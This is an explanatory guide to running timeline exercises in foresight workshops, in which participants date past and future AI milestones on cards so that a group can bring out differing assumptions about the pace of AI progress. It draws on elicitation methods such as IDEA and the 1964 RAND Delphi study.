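# Timeline exercises in foresight workshops: bringing out assumptions about the pace of AI progress

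## What is a timeline exercise, and what does it ask about AI?

A timeline exercise is a workshop activity in which people place events on a dated line and then discuss the placements. When the subject is artificial intelligence, some of the events are past milestones whose dates anyone can look up, such as the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The rest are AI developments that have not happened, and participants estimate their dates. The aim is to get people talking about how fast they think AI has progressed and how fast they expect it to progress.

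In an invented example, five people who plan training courses for the building trades meet in October 2026 to discuss what AI means for their apprentices. The facilitator asks whether AI is moving fast, and all five say yes. Each of them then gets ten cards. Five cards name past milestones: the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov, IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AlphaGo's win, and the releases of the language model GPT-3 and the chatbot ChatGPT. The other five name future events, including "a robot wires a new house". Everyone writes a year on each card and sticks it to the wall. Their dates for the past events are a little off. On the wiring card, one person has written 2030 and another 2045. The two have shared an office for years without knowing they disagreed. The fifteen-year difference affects whether they should rewrite the course now or leave it alone.

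Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, found a similar disagreement among his colleagues. In March 1951 he and they approved an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls later asking each colleague what odds they had had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, even though they had worked on the text together. They disagreed about odds rather than dates, so the story is an analogy, not evidence about timeline exercises.

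AI researchers may also assume that they agree with one another more than they do. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Only 10% answered "a lot" and 44% answered "not much", yet the dates that respondents gave ranged very widely. These results are consistent with respondents overestimating agreement but don't prove it, since a person whose date is near the middle is right to answer "not much".

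### Between foresight and forecasting

Foresight is structured thinking about several possible futures in order to plan. Forecasting states what is likely and when. The United Nations Development Programme's *Foresight for Strategic Planning Toolkit* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that foresight does not claim to know what will happen. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK's Government Office for Science, adds a reason for the distinction. Most forecasting models project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the system works, and they become less reliable over longer periods because the system changes.

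A timeline exercise combines forecasting and foresight. Participants make a forecast, however rough, when they write a year on a card, and the group's work with that year is foresight.

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, a web page last updated in June 2026, is purely a forecast. It lists, in date order, the median predictions of forecasters on two public platforms, Metaculus and Manifold. The page looks much like the timeline on the wall at the end of a workshop, but readers see only the median and can't ask someone who expected something else to explain why, as they could in a workshop.

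Some AI workshops have used dates this way. In the one described in *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*, each participant wrote a five-stage story running from the present to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Participants then reviewed the stories in groups of three, using forecasts as prompts. For one prompt, they considered what their own median date would be if a colleague's story came true up to a given stage. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar to governments in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They advise using forecasts to structure scenarios and preparing for a range of them rather than planning around a single date.

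The mixture has two drawbacks. A year written down in two minutes is a poor forecast by a forecaster's standards, and asking for a single year can narrow people's thinking to one future, which foresight practitioners try to avoid. Letting participants give a range reduces this narrowing, so a placement is the date, or range of dates, that a participant assigns to an event.

### Sitra's Time Travel tool

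The simplest documented timeline exercise comes from Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, and takes 15 to 30 minutes. *Time Travel*, by Poussa and Ylikoski, describes it for people working alone or in groups of two to four. Participants choose a topic and write it at the present moment on a worksheet timeline. They look back ten years, then five, and note what has changed and what has happened. Then they look ten years ahead and note what could happen. If time remains, they draw connections between the past and future halves.

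Poussa and Ylikoski's reason for looking back in an exercise about the future is that people tend to imagine the future as largely similar to the present. Seeing how much changed in the last ten years makes it easier to believe that the next ten could bring as much change. For a group discussing AI in October 2026, ten years back is seven months after AlphaGo's win and six years before ChatGPT's release. In its toolkit, the Government Office for Science similarly suggests opening a session by exploring the recent developments that led to the present. Both give a rationale for looking back, but neither offers a trial in which groups that looked back did better than groups that did not.

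Time Travel, an exercise in Sitra's *The Futuremaker's toolbox*, doesn't mention AI or ask participants to date named events. Participants fill in whatever comes to mind, so two groups can list different events and never discover that they disagree. A facilitator can turn it into a timeline exercise about AI by giving everyone the same list of AI events and asking for a year for each, though the full procedure for a timeline exercise has more steps. The toolbox invites users to adapt its tools boldly.

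The discussion in a timeline exercise matters more than the finished timeline. The McGuinness Institute (2024), a New Zealand think tank, makes this point about a related tool called Pace Layers, in which people sort the parts of a society by how quickly they change. It says that mapping together is valuable because people explain why they would put something in a certain place, thereby "surfacing held assumptions".

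### What a placement can bring out

The most important assumption here is the pace assumption, an often unstated belief about how much AI changes in a given time. *Futures and foresight*, a guide from the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI), starts from the idea that everyone has mental models of the future, whether they realise it or not. People reveal more of their model by giving a date than by saying "AI is moving fast", which reveals almost nothing about it.

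A timeline exercise can expose a belief about how fast AI has progressed. Suppose one of the five course planners writes 2019 on the AlphaGo card. That puts about three years between AlphaGo and ChatGPT, when the actual gap was more than six and a half. If she uses the shorter gap to judge the coming years, she is starting from a pace faster than the real one. But she may just be bad at remembering dates, so the facilitator has to ask which it is.

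The exercise can also expose a belief about how fast AI will progress. Whoever wrote 2030 on the wiring card has allowed about four years for robots to get from what they can do in late 2026 to wiring a whole house. But a date depends on both how fast AI moves and how far it has to go, so two people can write 2045 for different reasons. One may think robotics is slow, while the other thinks robotics is quick but wiring is much harder than it looks. For some kinds of work, a group can check its sense of speed against the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

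A date also doesn't show whether the person expects steady progress or a jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where AI models' performance rose sharply once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as the models grew. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. A participant who expects one may well write 2040 and mean thirteen years of little progress followed by a sudden change.

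Finally, placements can expose beliefs about which AI abilities must come first. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to install the wiring in a new home within 17 years, and of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22. A participant who puts the theorems well ahead of the wiring disagrees with that forecast about which work is harder for machines. A workshop shows each person's order better than the survey does, because everyone dates every card. Each researcher in the survey dated only four of the 39 tasks, so the survey's order comes from averaging different people's answers.

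A participant may put one event in 2030 and another in 2034 without thinking that the second depends on the first. To find out, a facilitator can ask whether they would move the 2034 card if the first event didn't happen.

### Capability date and adoption date

Before reading any of this into the fifteen-year gap, the facilitator should check that both people gave dates for the same event. The capability date is when an AI system can first do something, and the adoption date is when many people or firms use it to do so. The person who wrote 2030 might have pictured one robot wiring one new house well enough to pass inspection, while the person who wrote 2045 might have pictured ordinary builders routinely hiring robots. "A robot wires a new house" fits both pictures, so both people could be right.

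To prevent this confusion, Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", and defined a single task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in under a year if it chose to. The instructions may not have worked. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation, from truck driver to surgeon, only by 2116. The authors call this gap surprising because the two questions are so alike, and one explanation they consider is that people read the occupation question as requiring adoption, despite its wording. Sarma and colleagues later read it that way in print, writing that the occupation forecast "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models drafted most of their text, and the human authors checked it. A workshop group is likely to miss the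 distinction too, since a research organisation's reviewers did.

Agreeing on a definition removes only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement about advanced AI to different definitions and targets, but they also report that people with similar training, in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In the invented workshop, if the facilitator adds "for the first time, and it passes inspection" to the card and asks for new dates, the 2045 estimate might move to 2039 while the 2030 estimate stays the same. The wording would then explain six of the fifteen years between the original estimates, leaving a nine-year difference worth discussing.

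### Median and spread

Suppose the five new dates, in order, are 2030, 2031, 2033, 2036 and 2039. The group median is the middle date, 2033. The spread is the gap between the dates a quarter and three quarters of the way through the ordered list. With five people, those are the second and fourth dates, 2031 and 2036, so the spread is five years, although the earliest and latest dates are nine years apart.

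The median and the spread both ignore how extreme the outermost answers are. If the last person had written 2070, the median would still be 2033 and the spread would still be five years. This helps when someone writes down a silly number, but it hides useful information when the person at the far end knows something about house wiring that the others don't. It is better to leave all the cards on the wall than to replace them with a summary. The median is also fragile in a group this small. If the person in the middle changes their answer from 2033 to 2035, the median moves two years even though nothing about AI has changed.

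A timeline exercise doesn't measure AI progress. A median of 2033 only summarizes what five people expect. Even if all five had written 2033, the robot could still arrive in 2028 or not at all. Adding experts helps only to a point, and Grace and colleagues themselves caution against treating AI researchers' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. A group that wants to know how fast AI is moving needs outside evidence, such as test results over several years for capability dates, or counts of the firms using a system for adoption dates. During the workshop, participants can mark only the cards for past milestones right or wrong.

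## How is the exercise run, step by step?

A facilitator has to put the procedure together from workshop guides and elicitation research, the study of how to get usable estimates from people. The guides explain how to get a group to build a timeline on a wall, and the research explains why everyone should commit to an answer before hearing anyone else's.

The most complete workshop guides are *Timelines* from ITCILO, the International Labour Organization's training centre, and *Timelines* from ETUI, the European Trade Union Institute, which is an online adaptation. In both, participants add events to a shared line and then discuss it. The course planners discovered that they disagreed about house wiring by each dating the same list of events, but neither guide includes that step.

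*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a method called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). People answer privately, see everyone's answers, discuss them, and then answer privately again. The guide is for conservation scientists estimating quantities such as the number of starfish on a reef, although some of the same researchers have also tested the protocol in geopolitical forecasting. Applying it to AI dates on a wall timeline is this report's inference.

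The minutes below are estimates for a dozen people and ten cards.

| Step | Minutes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the question and time span | Beforehand | ITCILO and ETUI |
| 2. Prepare the cards | Beforehand | ITCILO, for groups new to the topic; wording from forecasting platforms |
| 3. Each person places every card privately | 20 | Hemming and colleagues |
| 4. Post all placements at once | 10 | Inferred from elicitation research |
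| 5. Reveal the true dates of past milestones | 10 | Inferred |
| 6. Discuss the widest gaps | 30 | Hemming and colleagues; ITCILO also ends with a discussion |
| 7. Each person places the future cards again | 10 | Hemming and colleagues |
| 8. Record both rounds | 10 | Hemming and colleagues; photographs from ITCILO |

### The question and the line

The question should come from a decision the group faces. The course planners have to decide whether to rewrite their course, so they could ask when AI systems and robots will be able to do the work their apprentices are learning. A question as broad as "What is the future of AI?" doesn't help a facilitator choose which cards to use.

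Advice on the time span varies. Sitra's Time Travel tool looks ten years back and ten ahead. The forecaster Paul Saffo recommends looking back twice as far as you look forward, a rule the Long Now Foundation lists among the highlights of his 2007 article on forecasting. Both are rules of thumb. One of the planners first dated the wiring card 2045, so their line should reach at least that far, and Saffo's rule would then start it in the late 1980s. Starting in 1996, just before Deep Blue's win, would give them a round 50 years but leave out a decade that included a slump in AI funding, which matters if the aim is to see how uneven progress has been.

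On a linear timeline, every year gets the same width. Everyday Ethics' *Multi-Lifespan Timeline* fits 200 years on a sheet of butcher paper 160 inches wide, or 0.8 inches a year, which puts AlphaGo and ChatGPT about five inches apart. This scale is too cramped for a timeline of AI. If the same sheet covers only the planners' 50 years, each year gets 3.2 inches, slightly more than the width of an ordinary sticky note.

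It is safer to keep the main line linear and, if the notes pile up, redraw the crowded years on a separate sheet underneath, though this advice is also inference. Stretching the line would give more room to the near future, where AI forecasts cluster (more than half of the 125 entries on AI Digest's timeline fall by the end of 2030). But people will compare gaps by eye, and on a stretched line one year in the 2020s can look as long as five in the 2040s.

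### Choosing past milestones

In the usual version of the ITCILO exercise, participants write the events themselves. ITCILO suggests surveying participants beforehand and preparing cue cards if they don't know the topic's history. For a timeline exercise about pace, prepared cards are useful even with a knowledgeable group, because disagreements about an event's date show up only when participants place the same event.

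The planners' original past cards were Deep Blue (May 1997), Watson (February 2011), AlphaGo (March 2016), GPT-3 (June 2020) and ChatGPT (November 2022). All five are famous successes, and the gaps between them shrink from almost fourteen years to five, then a little over four, then about two and a half. Anyone who continues the pattern will expect the next big success very soon, but the pattern depends on which cards the facilitator chose. Without GPT-3, the last gap would be six years and eight months, longer than the one before it.

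The list also leaves out stalls and broken promises. After Watson won *Jeopardy!*, IBM tried to turn it into a tool for doctors, but in January 2022 the company agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. With these two cards on the wall, the group can see that winning a quiz show in 2011 did not lead to a thriving medical business within a decade. Neither ITCILO nor ETUI reports trying different lists, so the effect of a list of successes on people's own estimates is an inference from the arithmetic.

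Some workshop guides already have participants include negative events. In Wageningen University & Research's *Tool 15*, participants plot disappointments as well as successes. In Inflexion's *Historical Scan*, a warm-up for school staff, participants write positive and negative milestones on notes, each with the month and year.

A failure card needs a date that someone can check, and many good stories don't have one. Fortune (2022) reported that Musk had talked of putting Tesla's Optimus robot in people's homes, after demonstrations that left it unclear whether the robot could fold clothing or put away dishes. To make a card from this, the facilitator would have to find a specific promise with a deadline and check whether Tesla met it. Stunts also make poor cards. ChatGPT wasn't built to play chess, so the single loss described in IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 "wrecked" ChatGPT in chess*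 is weak evidence of a stall.

A stall also doesn't mean that a field is finished. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation, Saffo joked that new technologies take 20 years to have an overnight success, and suggested looking for an easy win in a field that had been failing for that long. Including two failures among five cards is a judgement about balance, since five failures would mislead a group as badly as five successes.

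### Writing a future event that has a date

Suppose the facilitator writes "AI does science" on a card. One participant could reasonably say that this has already happened. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, sent unedited, fully AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers scored one of them 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as planned. Another participant might take the card to mean that an AI system makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. If they write 2025 and 2045, we can't tell from the 20-year gap whether they disagree about pace, because they are dating different events.

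The card needs a resolution criterion, a stated test by which anyone could tell that the event has happened. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus recommends asking whether a genuine clairvoyant could tell you definitively if the event happened, a check it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. One of its examples of a question that is hard to settle this way is whether an AI will exhibit a goal its human creators didn't supply, since it is unclear how to tell one type of AI goal from another. The remedy is to replace the broad question with several specific ones.

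"AI does science" could become a capability card and an adoption card:

> **Capability:** *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell* accepts, for the first time, a research article for which an AI system chose the question, designed the study, analysed the results and wrote the text. People may tell the system to produce an article and may do laboratory work on its instructions, but may not otherwise help. The article discloses this.

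> **Adoption:** Three independent scientists draw 20 research articles at random from one year of the same journals and find that at least 10 meet the test on the capability card.

The adoption card uses the sampling method from a Manifold question about AI research. In that question, judges look at 20 papers and decide whether at least ten came from an agent that worked for hours while the human was away.

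Some of the detailed wording on the capability card is meant to prevent arguments that other people have already had. A Manifold question about AI writing for a prestigious philosophy journal forbids any human help, suggestions or commentary. A commenter asked how a system could write anything in particular if nobody was allowed to tell it what to write. The reply was that telling it to write a suitable paper didn't count as help. The card includes a disclosure rule because journals and conferences usually lack tools that reliably detect AI-generated work, as Scientific American reported. The card has to specify a paper *by* an AI system because Sakana AI has published a paper *about* its AI scientist in *Nature*.

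Even an everyday verb can refer to several different events. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of asking whether the robotaxi company Waymo will "expand to London", which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, all months apart. Rethink Priorities describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. By late 2021 the bet needed an arbiter, partly because nobody had defined "regularly sell".

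A short headline can also cover two different tests. Manifold has two questions headed "Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess by EOY 2028?" The original is about blind chess, and its author will decide whether a system counts as a language model based on what the media and the system's developers call it. The duplicate allows any format but forbids the model from using a chess engine, a calculator or other outside software. Participants who read only the headline could be estimating a date for either event, so the card should state the test.

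A card tied to a test score, such as "AI scores 90%", should also name the version of the test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records behind AI forecasts, found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the same scale. Metaculus's *Question Approval Checklist* has two other practices worth copying, which are to write absolute dates and to list a fallback source in case the first one can't settle the matter.

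### Using AI Digest's timeline

The facilitator can take events from AI Digest's timeline instead of inventing them all. Its 125 entries range from a robot making coffee in an unfamiliar house to AI replacing most call-centre workers. Each entry is only a headline with a probability and a deadline, so the facilitator needs to find the resolution criterion in the original question.

The deadline can differ from the date when forecasters expect the event. For example, three rows cover much the same event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Forecasters give it a 49% chance of arriving before 2030, 57% before 2031 and 84% before 2046. The even-odds date is therefore around the start of 2030, well before the 2046 deadline.

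The June update will be out of date by an October workshop, so the facilitator should search for news of each chosen event that week and move a card to the past set if its event has met the card's test. An entry such as "AI makes a novel scientific discovery" will probably start an argument about whether it has already happened, so the facilitator should tighten its test or leave it out.

Participants shouldn't see the forecasts before they have placed their own cards. Hemming and colleagues warn that experts may anchor on background information, even on irrelevant numbers in it, and recommend holding it back until after the first round.

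### Ten cards

Here is a revised set for the course planners. The first five are past milestones and the last five are future events.

| Card | Test on the back | True date, or type of future card |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov | IBM's computer wins a match against the world chess champion | May 1997 |
| 2. AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | The program wins their five-game match | March 2016 |
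| 3. Tesla's coast-to-coast deadline passes | The end of the period in which Musk said a Tesla would drive itself across the United States | December 2017 |
| 4. IBM gives up much of Watson Health | IBM announces an agreement to sell its health data and analytics products | January 2022 |
| 5. ChatGPT comes out | OpenAI opens it to the public | November 2022 |
| 6. A robot makes coffee in a strange house | It finds the kitchen, the tools and the ingredients, and makes a cup without human help | Capability |
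| 7. A language model beats a top grandmaster | With no chess engine or other outside software, it wins one game against someone rated 2,700 or more who is trying to win | Capability |
| 8. AI produces an article for a leading journal | The capability test above | Capability |
| 9. AI produces half of leading journals' articles | The adoption test above | Adoption |
| 10. A robot wires a new house | It does so for the first time, and the wiring passes inspection | Capability |

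The coffee card follows a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed. According to the Manifold question on this test, no robot had passed it. The question was still open in May 2026, when traders put the chance of a robot passing before 2029 at 73%. The first of the two chess questions was still open in March 2026. Both checks are too old to rely on in October, so these cards need the same search as the rest.

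Cards 8 and 9 provide a consistency check. Half of the sampled articles can't meet the test before one article has, so a participant who dates card 9 earlier than card 8 has probably misread a card. Cards 6 and 10 have no such logical order, but if a participant expects robots to wire houses before they can make coffee in one, the reasons should be interesting.

The planners may want an adoption card for wiring too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts a robot as in production deployment when it has proven economic value, meets the field's safety and quality thresholds and is in commercial use. To make this something people can date, they could use the card to ask when robots will do most of the wiring in one in ten new homes.

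### Marking uncertainty

For a past milestone, participants write one month and year. For a future event, they mark the dates by which they think it is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. The planner who put AlphaGo in 2019 might mark the wiring card at 2029, 2033 and 2044. Her middle date goes into the group median. The other two show that she thinks a robot electrician could exist by 2029 or could still not exist in 2043.

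The line also needs two boxes at its right-hand end. The first is for "after the end of the line", here after 2045. Metaculus similarly advises its question writers to leave a range open if the answer has even a small chance of falling outside it. The second is for "never". If someone thinks a robot has only a 70% chance of ever wiring a house, there is no date by which the event is 90% likely, so their 90% mark goes in "never", even though their 50% mark might be at 2038.

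Participants should mark the extremes first. Hemming and colleagues ask for the lowest and highest estimates before the best guess, so that people consider reasons for extreme values and don't anchor on the number they favour. They also warn that many experts find it hard to give estimates at fixed percentages, so they suggest asking for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure the person is that the truth lies between the first two.

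To compare people who gave different levels of confidence, they rescale everyone's range:

- new early date = B − (B − L) × S/C
- new late date = B + (U − B) × S/C

B is the best guess, L and U are the earliest and latest dates, C is the person's confidence in that range, and S is the confidence level used for everyone. Suppose a planner says 2030 at the earliest, 2042 at the latest, and 2034 as a best guess, and is 60% sure of the range. For a shared level of 80%, the early date is 2034 − 4 × 80/60, or about 2029, and the late date is 2034 + 8 × 80/60, or about 2045. These dates can be used as the 10% and 90% marks if the person thinks the event is as likely to come before the range as after it. The formula cannot represent "never", so the facilitator has to ask about that separately.

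### Group size, time and remote sessions

Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20 people, and cite evidence that adding people beyond 6 to 12 improves a group's estimates only slightly. Five course planners can still discover that they disagree, but inviting a few electricians would help. Academic Impressions' *The Future Timeline Design* is designed for 48 people with ten notes each and requires 50 feet of wall. With the ten cards used here, a dozen people produce 60 past dates and 180 future marks, so each card should have its own row.

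ETUI allows less than 30 minutes for its timeline, Inflexion about an hour and Academic Impressions up to 75 minutes. The table at the start of this section adds up to 90 minutes because it includes a second private round, which none of those formats has. If time is short, it's better to use fewer cards than to skip the discussion.

Remote groups can use an online whiteboard, and ETUI advises giving participants time to try the tool first. Most shared boards show each note as soon as someone adds it. Unless the board can hide notes, participants should send their dates through a form or spreadsheet, and the facilitator can post them together. The protocol also works remotely. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a remote trial in which 76 participants, in eight groups, estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Remote rounds are slow, and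 Hemming and colleagues allow about two weeks for the first one.

### From the first placement to the discussion

People may need encouragement to start. Stein, Ghantous and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evolving Foresight Skills* a Dubai workshop where they gave foresight practitioners a prepared timeline of their own field to extend. The first group hesitated until the organisers reassured them that every contribution was useful. Course planners may hesitate too, so the facilitator should tell them that the past cards are not a test of their knowledge.

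Everyone then places all ten cards without talking. When they have finished, all the placements go up together. Software teams do much the same in planning poker, a game for estimating the size of a task. The University of St Andrews' *Planning poker* (2015) explains that players reveal their cards together so that nobody's estimate influences anyone else's.

Whether to attach names to the estimates is a harder choice. In the Agile Alliance's description of planning poker, the people with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasoning, so the group knows who they are. Hemming and colleagues use codenames instead. Codenames are safer if a manager is in the room. The facilitator can then ask whether anyone would like to make the case for a date such as 2039, and the person who wrote it doesn't have to speak.

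Participants see the true dates only now, so nobody could have used them to adjust their first estimates of the future. The planner who put AlphaGo in 2019 learns that it was 2016, and can consider whether she would still put the wiring robot in 2033.

The group then discusses only the cards with the widest gaps between dates. Hemming and colleagues suggest asking what could make the estimates high or low. For dates, the most useful version is probably "What would have to be true for this to come two years earlier?" Suppose the planner who wrote 2030 for the wiring robot answers that one would need to be in testing on building sites by next year. He is assuming that the technology is nearly ready. The planner who wrote 2039 answers that inspectors would have to approve robot wiring sooner. She may agree with him about the technology, but her later date comes from an assumption about regulation.

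Other questions help to bring out different assumptions:

- What exactly did you picture happening on that date?
- What would have to go wrong for it to come five years later?
- Which past card, if any, were you thinking of when you chose the date?
- Does anything else on the wall have to happen first? (The UK government's worksheet *Roadmapping* includes a similar question about milestones.)
- What news in the next year would make you move the card?

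### Placing the cards again

After the discussion, everyone privately dates the future cards a second time and may leave every date unchanged. Hemming and colleagues say the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguity and share evidence, not to reach consensus. The Agile Alliance likewise warns that forcing a planning-poker group to converge can erase the information about uncertainty in a wide spread of estimates.

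A few changed answers can shift the group's mean a lot. In one of Hemming and colleagues' examples, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. All but one estimated 0.5 or less, but the outlier raised the mean to 10.16. After the discussion, only three people changed their estimates, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. This is a single example chosen by advocates of the method, and a median would have moved much less.

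The record should have one line per person per card in each round, with a codename, the three marks and a few words of explanation. The explanation matters because by the second round people have both seen the true dates and heard the discussion, and the marks alone can't show which of the two changed their minds. Photographs of the wall are a useful backup. The facilitator should also write down the exact wording of each card in each round. If the group added "and it passes inspection" halfway through, a later date in the second round may mean only that the card now describes a harder task.

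## What variants exist, where do they come from, and what does each bring out?

The exercise described so far combines two older practices. The wall comes from facilitators who had groups rebuild their shared past on a long sheet of paper, and the private dates come from researchers at RAND who sent experts questionnaires asking when inventions would arrive. Most variants draw more on one practice than the other. A group needs exact dates to find out whether its members disagree about pace, but not if it only wants to hear everyone's story.

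### Rebuilding a shared past

The Historical Scan, Inflexion's warm-up for school staff, belongs to the first practice. It came from the Institute of Cultural Affairs in Canada, through a guide from Canada's International Development Research Centre. People think of the events of the past three years that mattered most to them, at home, at work or in the wider world. They discuss these in pairs, write each event on a note and add it to a timeline on the wall, stacking notes that describe the same event. The group then walks along the timeline in date order before discussing what to name each period and where the turning points came.

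For a group interested in pace, the names people give to periods are the most useful part. Suppose the five course planners ran a scan about AI, and one called the years since 2023 "the flood" while another called them "the pilot projects". Those two could agree on every date on the wall and still remember AI changing at different speeds.

Three years is too short for this subject, though. A line drawn in October 2026 would start in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, so the group's history of AI would begin with chatbots already in everyday use. The planners would also agree on each event's date through discussion, which Inflexion considers essential to the exercise. Anyone who had thought an event happened two years later than it did could adopt the agreed date without saying so, and the facilitator would never learn about the error.

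Marvin Weisbord and Sandra Janoff built a planning conference, Future Search, around a similar opening. It usually brings together 60 or more people from all parts of an organisation or community and runs over three days. Participants start by filling in three long timelines, one for their own lives, one for the world, and one for the organisation or topic. Small groups look for patterns across the three. Participants then move on to present trends, the future they would like, and what they can agree to do.

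Keeping three lines helps a facilitator find out which experience of AI a participant's assumptions about pace are based on. An electrician might crowd the world line with AI events from 2022 onwards and put nothing about AI on her own. She has seen AI move fast in the news but barely change her work. If she expects a robot electrician in 2045, the facilitator can ask which of those two lines she had in mind when she chose that date.

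Future Search is a poor way to study disagreement because it aims to find common ground. When a group can't settle a difference, facilitators note it and move on. In a timeline exercise about the pace of AI progress, those unsettled differences are the ones worth half an hour of discussion.

### The 1964 Delphi study

Delphi is a method of questioning experts over several rounds without bringing them together. RAND researchers worked on the ideas behind it from 1948, and Daye (2018) shows that its creators repeatedly changed the procedure in its early years. The version closest to a timeline exercise is in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), which collected experts' dates for inventions up to 50 years ahead. Gordon and Helmer called this "forecasting" but meant mapping out possible futures, which is closer to foresight.

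Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and just over half of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, including one on automation, each received four questionnaires about two months apart. An average of 14 or 15 people per panel replied in each round, so the groups in this famous study were not much bigger than a workshop of a dozen people.

The report explains the procedure using the panel on scientific breakthroughs:

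1. Panel members listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could achieve within 50 years. The researchers boiled these down to 49.
2. For each invention, members gave the probability that it would arrive in each of several periods. The researchers worked out the year by which each person thought it had an even chance, then took the median and the quartiles.
3. The researchers announced where the panel roughly agreed and asked anyone who strongly differed to explain why. They reworded some of the remaining items and asked about them again.
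4. They passed on the minority's reasons with the majority's view, and asked for dates once more.

The IDEA protocol follows much the same sequence, except that its experts discuss their answers. Gordon and Helmer deliberately left discussion out to keep persuasive or prominent experts from swaying the others, and to spare anyone the embarrassment of abandoning an opinion in public.

These are some of the automation panel's dates. The last column gives the range that held the middle half of the answers.

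| Event | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control tracks every aircraft and predicts its path | 1974 | 1970–1977 |
| Automatic decision-making is widespread in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
| A machine scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| A direct link between brain and computer extends a person's intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
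| International agreements guarantee the world's people an economic minimum out of automation's output | 2024 | 2018–2100 |

We can learn as much about the panel from the order of the events as from the dates. Its median date for sharing out the wealth was 34 years later than its median for the high-IQ machine. The panellists apparently thought that engineers would move much faster than governments. However, the medians may come from different people's answers, and nobody asked the panellists about the gap itself.

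The IQ machine item also shows how much a date depends on the wording. The item originally read "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". In the next round the researchers asked instead about a machine that understands IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 1985 to 2025. For the last round they added that "understands" meant only that the machine could respond to printed questions. The median moved to 1990, and the range of the middle half narrowed from 40 years to 16.

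Gordon and Helmer present this as an example of clearer wording producing agreement, though they admit they found no general pattern of this. But the first change also gave the panel an easier event to date, since a machine could score 150 on a test without being the most significant intelligence on earth. The second change looks more like a real clarification, but even there, people had seen a summary of one another's answers in between, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of the feedback.

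On a typical repeated question, the final spread of answers was five eighths of the original. The automation panel converged least, ending at 73% of its original spread. Some of the convergence probably came from people learning from each other's reasons, and some from people moving towards the middle. According to the report, seeing the range of other people's answers exerts a mild social pressure, and dropouts and newcomers made the comparison less clear.

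Two other patterns in the answers are useful for reading a wall of dates. First, the middle half of the answers spanned, on average, about as many years as the median was away. For an event with a median of 2000, 36 years away, the middle half typically ran from 1988 to 2024. Second, three of the panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident the event would have happened, and that year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds year. A course planner whose even-odds date is ten years away and whose 90% date is only twelve years away is much more confident than the 1964 experts were. Her confidence may be justified, but she should be able to explain it.

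The study's first question to the science panel was leading. It included the claim that it was "easy to observe" that innovation was steadily speeding up, and that inventions were taking less and less time to reach use. Panellists who then gave early dates may have been repeating the researchers' assumption about pace. The main procedure also included no past milestones against which to check a panellist's sense of speed.

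Gordon and Helmer are more critical of other parts of their study. They think perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and they regret asking for a single date for developments that happen gradually. They also say they should have pressed people with unusual opinions harder for their reasons. A workshop can draw out those reasons better than a postal questionnaire, provided these people feel safe enough to speak.

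### Longer lines and invented news

Other designers kept the shared wall but changed what goes on it. The Multi-Lifespan Timeline covers a century back and a century forward on a sheet of butcher paper, with separate rows for social and technological events. Participants fill in both rows, so they have to decide whether a new technology changes society or a social change creates the need for it, and how long one takes to follow the other.

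A course planner might place "robots wire most new houses" at 2040 in the technology row and "the trade requires a robot supervisor's licence" at 2065 in the social row. The 25-year gap reflects an assumption about how quickly regulators respond. The ten cards in the previous section would not have brought out this assumption because they include no social events.

The line is too cramped for AI, and it also covers a past century that participants mostly know little about first-hand. It suits questions about generations, such as what work grandchildren will do, better than near-term ones, such as whether to rewrite a course by next September.

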